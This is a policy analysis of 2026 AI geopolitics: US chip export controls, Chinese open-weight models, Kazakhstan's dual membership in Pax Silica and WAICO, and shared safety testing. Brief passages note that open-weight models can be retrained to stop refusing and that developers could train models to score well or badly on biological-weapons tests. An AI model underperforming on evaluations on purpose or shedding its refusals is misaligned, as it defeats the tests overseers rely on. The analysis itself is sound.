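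The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying US-owned buyers. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that officials see a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries. Officials clearly did not choose the five by bloc. Brazil and Indonesia signed the WAICO agreement, but Singapore is a founder of Pax Silica and had signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting technology only a day earlier. If joining the American coalition made chips easier to get, Singapore should have been among the last countries to need new licences.

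It is too early to say whether the rule will work. Data centres have to check whether their customers have direct or indirect Chinese owners (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), but a Chinese lab can hide behind shell companies or divide its work among several providers. The rule also seems to leave out data centres in the United States, because selling chips to an American company at home is not an export. Tan warned in May that blocking only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent in America instead. A bill that has passed the House would close both routes by treating remote access as an export.

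### The other countries that make chips

The United States cannot control advanced chips alone, because companies elsewhere make most of what goes into them. TSMC manufactures the H200 in Taiwan. ASML in the Netherlands and companies in Japan make essential chipmaking equipment, and South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI processors. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that Washington cannot slow China much without the allies that produce memory chips and chipmaking machines.

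The supply of memory shows how much one ally can matter. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production of AI chips. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that this could be around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. A decision by South Korea to sell more memory to China would therefore matter far more than Kazakhstan's signature on the WAICO agreement.

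The allies also bear much of the cost. When Japan agreed in 2023 to restrict exports of key chipmaking equipment, some politicians and executives in Tokyo worried about provoking Beijing and losing Chinese customers. Park wants Washington to acknowledge and offset these uneven costs. Some US senators would rather compel allies to comply, and Tang reports that one proposal would force countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions.

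### Models that cross borders as files

People in another country can download an open-weight model, so it doesn't have to be manufactured, shipped or cleared through customs. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up about a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in a little over two hours. The developer has already paid for the training, so another copy costs almost nothing.

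A model that large needs a server with several advanced chips. Chip controls can therefore limit how many people a government or company can serve with it, but they cannot stop anyone from having a copy.

Downloads are the most common measure of how far Chinese models have spread. Lazarus cites a Hugging Face count in which Alibaba's Qwen had, over six months, about 82% of the combined downloads of Qwen and the open models from Google and Meta. That share leaves out all other developers. Downloads can also understate use, since a company may download a large model once and serve millions of customers with it. People who use a Chinese model through an app or website are not counted.

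Chinese developers have gained many users by giving models away, but so far they earn much less than OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the two US companies' combined AI revenue.

Even the United States has not kept Chinese models out of its economy. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure,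 and to build up American open models.

A few examples cannot show how common it is to use Chinese models. But Airbnb can buy any American model, and if it still finds a Chinese one worth using, a poorer country has even more reason to use one.

### Minerals and the limits of American pressure

With minerals, China is the supplier and can threaten to stop selling. Tan puts its share of global magnet manufacturing at 93%, and the American defence industry depends on those magnets. In 2025 Washington extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies. Beijing imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths in response to both this extension and American tariffs. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year.

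SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia's chip sales to restart Chinese mineral shipments. He was defending a controversial decision, so he had a reason to make it sound unavoidable. But the administration has been cautious on other occasions too. According to Tang, Trump suggested in November 2026 that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The trade truce Trump wanted to protect helps keep minerals flowing, although he was not talking about minerals specifically.

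Pax Silica is meant to reduce dependence on Chinese minerals, and Kazakh mines could help. But China is strongest in refining and magnet-making, so new mines will do little to weaken its position until other countries build up those industries. Until then, China's hold on minerals limits how hard Washington can press on chips.

### Whether the controls have slowed China

The evidence that American controls slow China is strongest for chips. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at about 81,000 H100 equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on visits to several leading Chinese AI companies,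 reports that shortages of computing power are holding them back. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Washington should keep its controls because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia.

China trails the United States by much less in models than in chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, while the Commerce Department analysis cited by Axios put the American lead in models at about eight months. Chinese developers probably make up for much of their disadvantage in chips by using rented and smuggled ones, distilling American models and adopting more efficient methods.

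Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's success to efficiency gains from better memory management and synthetic data, and concludes that chip controls alone will largely fail to slow China down. But it also says that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, so DeepSeek might have done even better without them.

The controls have very likely slowed China, but nobody has a good estimate of how much of the remaining gap they caused. American AI companies also have far more revenue to spend on computing power, Huawei would probably trail Nvidia even without the controls, and Beijing has turned away chips it could have had.

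### Whether they have sped up Chinese substitutes

Chinese chipmakers are replacing Nvidia in China. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast by Bernstein analysts that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI processors could fall from 66% in 2024 to roughly 8% in the coming years. The research firm TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would have about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) examines that claim.

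Market share exaggerates this progress, because Chinese companies' share rises when Nvidia leaves even if they make no more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's most powerful chip has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. According to SemiAnalysis, using Huawei chips delayed the training of one DeepSeek model.

The cause is also uncertain. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls. Its treatment of the H200 suggests that it will now protect domestic chipmakers even when Washington is willing to sell, so loosening the controls may not keep China dependent. But the controls may have produced this attitude. Washington has cut China off several times, which gives it good reason to find another supplier, even if switching has drawbacks. The H200 episode therefore shows that selling again does not undo substitution, but not how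 fast substitution would have gone if Washington had never stopped selling.

### Whether excluded countries have become Chinese customers

The prediction that pressure drives other countries to China has the least evidence. Tan suggests that data centres in Southeast Asia might turn to Chinese chips, which come with fewer conditions, to avoid the cost of checking customers, and that governments there might then adopt Chinese technical standards. But he also notes that Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of chips to export. For now, this shortage limits the spread of Chinese chips to other countries more than American diplomacy does.

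There appears to be no documented case of a country switching to Chinese chips because Washington excluded it. The November rule may provide a rough test. If data centres in Malaysia and Thailand start ordering Huawei chips in 2027, while those in neighbouring countries that need no licence do not, the rule would be a likely reason.

Chinese models are spreading much faster, but price and quality could explain this without any resentment of Washington. The American companies in the House chairs' report chose Chinese models for those reasons, and foreign companies can do the same. Without a comparison between countries that faced pressure and similar ones that did not, we can't tell how many users the pressure itself has driven to Chinese models.

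Free models could eventually help China sell hardware. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models. If Chinese developers design their models to work best on those chips, countries that adopt the free models may later buy the hardware too. So far, however, even DeepSeek's models still run mostly on Western hardware, according to SemiAnalysis.

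### What wider diffusion means for safety

As capable models spread, more governments can run them without permission from a foreign company or state. This has some safety benefits. A hospital's systems can keep working during a diplomatic dispute, and a country's engineers can use a model to look for flaws in their own software. But criminals or careless agencies could also misuse models in more places, and fewer people could stop them.

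Suppose someone wants help with a cyberattack. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can refuse the request, close the account and fix a weakness for every user at once. The developer can do none of this if the attacker runs an open-weight model on rented chips, although the cloud company can still check who its customer is. If the attacker owns the chips, no cloud company can make that check. The attacker can also retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, and releasing a safer version doesn't change the copies people already have.

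Pressure on foreign users can make this worse. The American ban of June 2026 gave them a reason to prefer models that suppliers can't take away, and suppliers can't recall those models if they turn out to be dangerous.

Chatham House recommends several layers of control, because getting round all of them is harder than getting round one. Governments could limit the computing power available for training, restrict what users can ask of a model and at what scale, and check who is using advanced systems through the cloud. Chatham House warns that countries need shared arrangements for these controls, since people tend to exploit gaps between national rules. If each bloc made its own rules, there would be an obvious gap between them.

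Hidden and Chinese-made chips would also make a future agreement harder to verify. ChinaTalk estimates China's total computing power at between 1.8 million and 4.8 million H100 equivalents, so two governments that wanted to limit the largest training runs would first need a much better count. Rented chips are easier to monitor because cloud companies have the technical means to see how customers use them. Tan notes that American intelligence agencies might learn about Chinese developers' progress this way. If the November rule pushes those developers onto Chinese hardware, they will have less computing power, but the US government will also know less about how they use it.

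## Do middle powers comply, hedge or leave?

American controls on chips and minerals work partly through other countries, so their effect depends partly on how those countries react to pressure. A government pressed to choose between the US and China can comply by giving up its ties with one of them, hedge by keeping ties with both, or leave for the other side. Kazakhstan has hedged so far. A small model helps explain why, and why other governments might not.

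### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a state gains *a* from the US coalition and *c* from the Chinese one. Running both costs it *h*, in duplicate systems, extra staff and diplomatic effort. If it joins both, Washington punishes it with probability *p* by taking away *a*. The state can then expect (1 − *p*) × *a* + *c* − *h* from joining both, compared with *a* from joining the US coalition alone. Joining both is better when

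*c* − *h* > *p* × *a*

A state hedges when the extra gain from China, after costs, exceeds the expected loss from punishment. For example, if *a* = 10, *c* = 4 and *h* = 1, the extra gain after costs is 3, so the state hedges as long as *p* is below 0.3.

A credible threat works by raising *p*. At *p* = 0.1, joining both is worth 12, which beats the 10 from complying. If Washington expelled some other country and *p* rose to 0.5, joining both would be worth only 8, and the state would comply. If the state supplies a mineral that the United States needs, *p* falls, because Washington would hurt itself by punishing the state. At *p* = 0.2, joining both is worth 11, and the state hedges again.

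Less reliable American access lowers *a*. A state that expects occasional cut-offs whatever it does might value access at 8 and would hedge up to *p* = 0.375. If access were guaranteed and worth 15, that limit would fall to 0.2. Washington's threats are therefore more effective when its technology is more useful and its supply more dependable.

Leaving the US coalition for China's would bring the state only 4 in this example, so leaving would beat complying only if American access were worth less than 4. Even then, the state would do better by belonging to both coalitions unless punishment was quite likely. An annoyed government is therefore more likely to hedge than to defect.

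Whether a state should hedge also depends on what it would lose as punishment. The August 2026 draft letter reportedly threatened a place in Pax Silica, not access to chips. Suppose that place accounts for only 2 of the 10, because non-members can also buy American chips and models. The state then risks losing 2 to gain 3, so it should hedge even if it is certain that Washington will expel it. A place may well be worth little. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm that the State Department had chosen anyone to build the Panama cargo system, one of the coalition's most concrete projects.

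The model treats *p* as fixed, although Washington would find it easier to expel one hedging country than twenty. It omits punishment from Beijing and the way a country gets more tied to a supplier each year. It also rules out partial compliance, such as keeping both memberships but removing Chinese equipment from sensitive data centres. Finally, it assumes that security, prestige and cheap software can be measured on a single scale, which no finance ministry can do.

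### Why Kazakhstan signed twice in three weeks

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026, and his government signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. None of the other 24 Pax Silica signatories belongs to WAICO, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published in October by RUSI, a London defence think tank.

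Kazakhstan has long tried to stay on good terms with every major power. It borders both Russia and China, and Kassenova (2026), in *Kazakhstan*, calls it a "lightweight" by conventional measures whose location, oil and uranium still make it important to others. Kukeyeva, in *From Balancing to Active Hedging*, argues that the war in Ukraine pushed it to hedge more actively from 2022, and traces this policy through its relations with Russia, China, Europe, the United States, the Turkic states and the Gulf. Kazakhstan would therefore probably have wanted to join both AI coalitions even without pressure to choose.

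Kazakhstan also has economic reasons. Oil makes up about half of its exports, and its governments have promised for decades to diversify. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev devoted his annual address to AI in September 2025, and ten days later the country had an AI ministry. RUSI explains that the government wants AI to improve the state and the economy and to become an export industry. Kazakhstan can't supply the core technology itself.

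The two coalitions offer Kazakhstan different things. In the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026), Madiyev said the country wanted to do more than supply raw materials. He hoped Pax Silica would bring investment, technology and access to partners' markets, so that Kazakhstan could process its own minerals and make parts for batteries and semiconductors.

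WAICO offers Kazakhstan more of a say. Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai the day after the signing. He spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General, and said that no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI. The United States had no comparable role to offer, since Pax Silica has no council or votes and Kazakhstan was one of ten newcomers at the June summit.

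### American chips and Chinese partners

The United States supplies the layers that Kazakhstan would find hardest to replace. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips. The first started late, well before Pax Silica existed, because the country had to wait for an American export licence.

A much larger project is under way at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. In June 2026 the AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements there with Firebird, an American data-centre developer that works with Nvidia. RUSI reports a planned investment of $10 billion and 100,000 processors, including Nvidia's GB300 and its successor, Vera Rubin. The number of processors is more than seven times the roughly 13,200 GB300s that the Biden administration's abandoned cap would have allowed a country like Kazakhstan. Construction has begun,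 and the minister plans to open 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027, but most of the project has not yet been built.

American companies also provide software. Two of the main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, build on model weights Meta published. Google Cloud has agreed to run a node in Astana, the capital, and teachers across the country can use generative AI through OpenAI licences.

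China supplies parts of several layers, according to RUSI, though it is harder to tell how much. Kazakhstan launched another national language model, AlemLLM, with the Chinese company 01.AI. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) describes a joint project, DeepBas, to develop specialised models for managing water, and a Chinese course that taught Kazakh space engineers to use AI on satellite images for disaster warnings.

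Losing these projects would be a nuisance, but Kazakhstan could adapt a different open-weight model and find other research partners. But without American chips, Ekibastuz would have little hardware to run, and Chinese suppliers are too short of advanced chips to fill the gap. A threat to refuse export licences would therefore worry Kazakhstan much more than a threat to expel it from Pax Silica.

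The US rule of November 2026 on renting computing power to Chinese companies already affects the project. Kazakhstan wants to sell AI services abroad, and neighbouring China is a huge market. But Kazakhstan may have to turn Chinese customers away to get its chips, whichever coalitions it belongs to.

### Uranium, gallium and the fear of expulsion

Kazakhstan has some leverage through its uranium. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) reports that the country produced about 40% of the world's mined uranium in 2025. Kazakh uranium made up 28% of deliveries to American civilian reactor operators that year, second only to Canada's. Data centres need a lot of electricity, so the AI boom makes nuclear fuel more valuable.

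Kazakhstan also processes some of what it mines. The Ulba plant makes nuclear-fuel pellets and products from beryllium, tantalum and niobium, and other companies produce copper, titanium, silver, aluminium and zinc. Eurasian Resources Group plans to produce 15 tonnes of gallium a year and has a long-term deal to sell it to a Japanese buyer. The company says this would be enough to make Kazakhstan the world's second-largest producer after China, which dominates gallium production and has required export licences for the metal since 2023.

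American officials have shown plenty of interest in Kazakhstan. Sergio Gor, the US special envoy for the region, attended talks on critical minerals in Astana in June 2026, The Times of Central Asia reported. The plan for a US-Kazakh economic security zone came out of the Pax Silica summit the same month.

This gives Washington a reason to be gentle, but probably a weaker one than one would infer from the uranium figures. Expulsion from Pax Silica would not cancel any uranium contract, and Kazakhstan needs the income, so it could hardly stop selling to American utilities in protest. The bigger risk for Washington is to new projects, because getting gallium and processed metals from outside China would require years of cooperation from a government it had just humiliated.

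### Kazakhstan since the leak

Washington has sent Kazakhstan mixed signals. bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* notes that American officials have praised the country as a potentially essential supplier of minerals, while the draft letter sent the opposite signal. By September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* interpreted Washington's message to mean that dual membership might not last.

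Kazakh officials have said nothing publicly about the letter. On 18 August, four days after Reuters published the story, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform that would search scientific papers, test hypotheses and plan experiments. Eurasianet reads this and other recent projects as signs that Astana intends to keep its Chinese ties. That is probably right, but such agreements usually take longer than four days to arrange, so the timing is weak evidence of how the government reacted to the leak.

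Work with American companies also continued. On 2 October, Kazakhtelecom and two partners, one of them Firebird's Kazakh company, signed an initial agreement to build a data centre. If Washington were already punishing Kazakhstan for its second membership, a deal like this might have run into trouble, although the export licences will be a better test than a contract between companies.

In *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), a November opinion piece for The Astana Times, Allen Alekeyev thinks that Kazakhstan is giving each power a different role, offering Washington a platform for promoting American ideas about AI rules and Beijing an institutional presence. On 6 November, Tokayev and King Abdullah II of Jordan hosted a meeting on AI security for Central Asian leaders.

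Hosting meetings is an easy way to be useful to both sides, and neither has much reason to object. But it would do little to protect Kazakhstan if the Commerce Department refused a licence. Alekeyev himself accepts that dual membership has drawbacks and that the letter shows how limited Kazakhstan's options are.

Kazakhstan was not among the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, but neither were any of the other countries that joined the coalition in June. Its absence could still be an early sign of a quieter penalty, in which Washington leaves a hedging state in the coalition but does the important work without it. Helberg had told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably sign a week later, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*.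 It is unclear whether they did. If they have signed and Kazakhstan is never asked, a penalty will seem more likely.

Kazakhstan could also make a partial concession without publicly reversing its position. A government that had signed the WAICO agreement but not ratified it could delay ratification, telling Washington that it was not formally a member and Beijing that parliament had not had time to consider the agreement.

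### Countries that chose differently

These were the memberships of Kazakhstan and six others as of November 2026.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Signed June 2026 | Signed July 2026 |
| India | Signed February 2026 | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Signed before June 2026 | No |
| European Union | Signed June 2026 | No |
| Indonesia | No | Signed July 2026 |
| Uzbekistan | No | Signed by August 2026 |
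| France | Only through the EU | Apparently not |

India signed the Pax Silica declaration during the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers the occasion fitting because the declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors only once. ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* quotes Helberg at the ceremony in its title. Less than four months later, the US government barred foreigners, including Indians, from two of Anthropic's models.

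India went further in November by signing the San Francisco Declaration. Under the declaration, members should protect technologies that could give a hostile power a military or economic advantage, along with ports, energy grids and communications networks (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). Members should enforce their own national policies more strongly, so India still writes its own rules.

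India doesn't count as a country that gave in to pressure. Its soldiers fought Chinese troops on their disputed border in 2020, and it has since banned many Chinese apps. In the model's terms, its *c* was small from the start, so Washington hardly needed to threaten it. During the Cold War, by contrast, India accepted American conditions on a supercomputer while keeping its friendship treaty with Moscow.

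The United Arab Emirates is a better example of compliance. G42, its leading AI company, had close Chinese ties, and American officials worried that technology would pass through it to China. In late 2023 the company said it would phase out Chinese hardware, and it later sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, with security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. In May 2025 the two countries announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

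This all happened before Pax Silica existed. The reward for complying was access to chips and capital, and the conditions covered one company's equipment and investments, which American officials could check. The Emirates had little reason to regret the deal in June 2026, when The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reported that Helberg had promised to reaffirm the relationship. But Emirati users had lost access to Anthropic's newest models that same month, so complying had not made access certain.

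Indonesia was a founding signatory of WAICO, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Indonesia has stayed out of military alliances since independence, and an organisation open to every state fits that tradition better than an American coalition of trusted partners. Most other ASEAN members also signed, but Singapore and the Philippines, which belong to Pax Silica, did not.

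Uzbekistan has been more outspoken than Kazakhstan. It signed the WAICO agreement but wants closer cooperation with the United States. On 24 August, ten days after the leak, a presidential aide, Bobur Khodjaev, told a technology forum in Tashkent that American companies had the best chips and models, while China's open models were much cheaper. "And we would like to have access to both", he said. Eurasianet interprets his remarks as a veiled appeal to Washington. Uzbekistan has less to lose than Kazakhstan by saying this, because it hasn't joined a coalition from which Washington could expel it.

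### Europe signs but keeps its laws

The European Union joined Pax Silica in June and said within a week that its legislation was not up for negotiation. It could do both because the declaration is a political statement with no legal force, as the Commission confirmed to Euronews. This is also a form of hedging, although the EU is protecting its rules from American influence rather than keeping a seat in Shanghai.

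That did not satisfy France. Tao (2026) writes in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* that French critics called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe" and thought it contradicted the EU's plans for technological sovereignty. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state paper with an obvious interest in European disputes, but it takes the French criticism from Euronews.

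France is not among the 25 signatories in its own name and does not appear to have signed with China either. It is an imperfect example of a country outside both coalitions, because the Commission signed for the whole EU. France is also better placed than most countries to act on its doubts, because it has its own leading AI developer, Mistral, and plenty of nuclear power. But Mistral trains its models on Nvidia chips, so France still depends on the United States despite keeping out of Pax Silica.

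### Joining a coalition and buying its technology

Many of these countries signed with one power and use the other's technology. In January 2025 India's technology minister said the country would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, so that Indians could use them without sending data to China. The Emirates had removed Chinese hardware from its main AI company, G42, but in September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university produced K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

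Indonesia also uses American technology. Sahabat-AI, a family of Indonesian-language models that two Indonesian companies launched in 2024, is built on open models from Google and Meta. Data centres in Indonesia run on Nvidia chips, and some serve Chinese customers.

These examples suggest that governments and companies generally mix models freely, because an open model is cheap to adopt and easy to replace. They are much more careful with chips and related equipment, because the United States has the best products and can refuse to sell them. Bloc membership is therefore a poor guide to what a country uses, and a government could leave WAICO and keep using Chinese models.

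The mixture also makes the draft letter's demand rather odd. If officials are worried about Chinese engineers and equipment near American chips, the Emirati arrangement addresses that directly, whereas a country could satisfy the letter by leaving WAICO and still keep its Chinese hardware.

### Four months of evidence

Middle powers have most often hedged on technology so far, but Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both coalitions. No government is known to have left either coalition because of the leak.

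Most countries have joined neither Pax Silica nor WAICO. Pax Silica's 25 signatories are 24 states and the EU, and WAICO had 38 signatories by mid-August. Kazakhstan signed both, so the two groups include 61 states. Adding the 21 EU members covered only by the Commission's signature brings the total to about 82, out of 193 UN members. Some of the others may be deliberately avoiding a choice, but many probably have no invitation from the US and are in no hurry to answer China's.

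Kazakhstan is the only member of both Pax Silica and WAICO, but that does not prove that American pressure works. The 23 other states in Pax Silica could have applied to WAICO and did not, but most of them are American allies or close partners that showed no interest in WAICO before the leak. Kazakhstan's silence does not show successful defiance either, because there is no sign that Washington has sent the letter Kazakhstan would be defying. In the model's terms, Kazakhstan's government seems to think that *p* is low, and nothing has yet happened to change its mind.

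Reuters revealed the draft on 14 August 2026, so the record since then covers less than four months, a very short time for this kind of dispute. In the Cold War, Finland took 16 months to settle with Washington over two submersibles, even with its export licences frozen. Governments may also be making private promises that will become public only much later, as Sweden's did.

The Emirati case is the best evidence of how states respond to real pressure, and it suggests that they will give up Chinese hardware to get American chips. But the UAE is one rich country with a lot to offer, and it received a great deal in return. Kazakhstan may soon face a similar decision, because the 186 megawatts of capacity it plans to open at Ekibastuz in 2027 will be of little use until the US Commerce Department approves the chip exports.

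## Can rival blocs share safety standards?

Middle powers that mix American chips with Chinese models could check what they buy much more easily if the US and China tested AI the same way. American and Chinese experts still work on AI in several of the same international bodies and agree on some terms. They are much further from accepting each other's test results, especially for the most dangerous AI abilities.

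### From shared definitions to law

Countries need common definitions before they can share a safety standard. Nuclear regulators have an international scale for accidents, so a level 7 accident means the same thing in Japan as in France. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes similar agreed categories for AI risk.

Countries then need a common test method. The same model can get very different scores depending on its settings, the scoring rules and how hard the testers work to bring out its abilities.

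The next step is mutual recognition, in which one government accepts another's results without repeating the test. For ordinary products, a national accreditation body inspects the laboratories, and accreditation bodies around the world, including American and Chinese ones, accept one another's judgement through an association called ILAC. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts membership of such an arrangement as a sign that a country is ready for cross-border AI certification. But accredited laboratories would still need an agreed AI test to run.

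Finally, governments can write the standard into law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a company following an approved European standard has met the matching legal requirement. Tanner and colleagues report that European standards bodies approved the first standard for the Act in the summer of 2026. President Trump, by contrast, rejects global AI rules, and his executive order of June 2026 expressly rules out compulsory licensing of models. The United States could still agree on definitions and tests with other governments without requiring companies to follow them.

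Secrecy can make even definitions hard to share. The June order set up a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models", so foreign governments would struggle to copy it.

### A test for help with biological weapons

If Washington and Beijing wanted a common test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they could probably agree on what counts as help. They might define it, for example, as assistance that lets a person with ordinary laboratory training do something they could not do with a search engine.

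Writing the questions is harder because a detailed set could help someone make a weapon. A developer who obtained the questions could also train a model to do well or badly on them, which would make the test useless.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, recommends publishing how testers wrote and checked such test questions, but giving the questions themselves only to vetted recipients who need them. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, sorts results into those to publish, those to share with trusted experts and those to keep private. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American institutes should withhold some information even from partners in their own network.

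The United States and China could follow the same published instructions and each write their own secret test for biological weapons risks. But if a Chinese laboratory certified a model as safe, American officials could not repeat its test without the questions, or tell whether the testers had tried hard enough to get dangerous answers. They would have to take a rival's word, so mutual recognition of these tests would probably fail.

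Rival blocs could agree on how to check a safety claim without sharing all the information behind it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* finds that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable areas for cooperation between rivals. It cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. They could compare measuring methods without exchanging warhead designs.

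Open-weight models solve part of the problem, because American testers can download a Chinese model and try their own secret questions on it instead of relying on a Chinese certificate. Chinese testers cannot do this with the leading American models, whose developers keep the weights private.

### What the coalitions' texts promise

According to Magliveras, Article 3 of WAICO's founding agreement directs it to "align and coordinate AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards" and to promote interoperability, meaning that different countries' systems and rules should work together. "Align and coordinate" does not oblige a member to adopt any particular standard. The language about rules and standards is also stock phrasing. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* shows that the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional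 group that includes China and Russia, paired "governance rules, and technical standards" in a September 2025 text.

WAICO might still do more than the wording requires. Magliveras thinks it could produce legally binding principles without a new treaty, and that UN bodies would then find its work hard to ignore. When China proposed the organisation, foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

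Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), doubts that WAICO is best understood as a body that sets norms. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), she points out that Xi's announcements were about training, regional cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system. WAICO appears not to have published a safety standard so far.

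The AI Opportunity statement of June 2026, on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has no section on standards. Its signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment that fosters AI innovation" and want companies and others to be able to "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems". The statement presents testing as something governments should make easy and does not suggest that they should require it. It also does not define "secure" or "trusted".

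MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration as a commitment to growth "over strict regulations". That is a fair guess at the intention, but the declaration never mentions strict regulation or explains what to do when growth and safety conflict. Helberg is blunter in New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*, where he promises "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation" and resistance to "burdensome regulations".

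China's coalition therefore has an organisation that could write standards, but the American statement only sets out a view on regulation and comes with no such organisation. The two texts do not contradict each other. A voluntary safety test could be compatible with both, but a compulsory one would be hard to reconcile with the American statement.

### Would exclusivity reach technical bodies?

According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, the draft American letter warns that a Pax Silica signature "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. On an ordinary reading, signatories could still belong to the established standards bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) does not duplicate the work of a supply-chain coalition, and Americans take part in ISO. Its members are national standards institutes, some of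 them private, so a government's diplomatic promises may not cover them.

WAICO is a harder case because a single treaty covers both its technical work and its political membership. A government that left would lose its say in WAICO's standards but might still be able to use them, since Magliveras thinks the agreement probably lets WAICO sell services to non-members.

The passages Reuters published do not make clear whether a country could send engineers to WAICO as observers, or whether its private standards institute could work there without the government. They also do not show whether adopting a Chinese-backed test at home would count as accepting a conflicting expectation.

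These gaps could matter soon. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarking resources. A Greek laboratory could accept without joining WAICO, but a cautious official in Athens might still tell it to decline. If Washington wants only to discourage political membership, it could remove this doubt by adding a sentence that exempts technical work.

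### The forums and who attends them

| Forum | Members in 2026 | Output | United States takes part? | China takes part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards institutes | Formal standards | Yes | Yes |
| UN scientific panel | 40 individual experts | First report, July 2026 | No government seats | No government seats |
| UN Global Dialogue | 193 states | First session, July 2026 | Yes, at working level | Yes |
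| International AI Safety Report | Advisers from over 30 countries and organisations | Second report, February 2026 | Not in 2026 | Yes |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Testing guidance, February and July 2026 | Yes | No |

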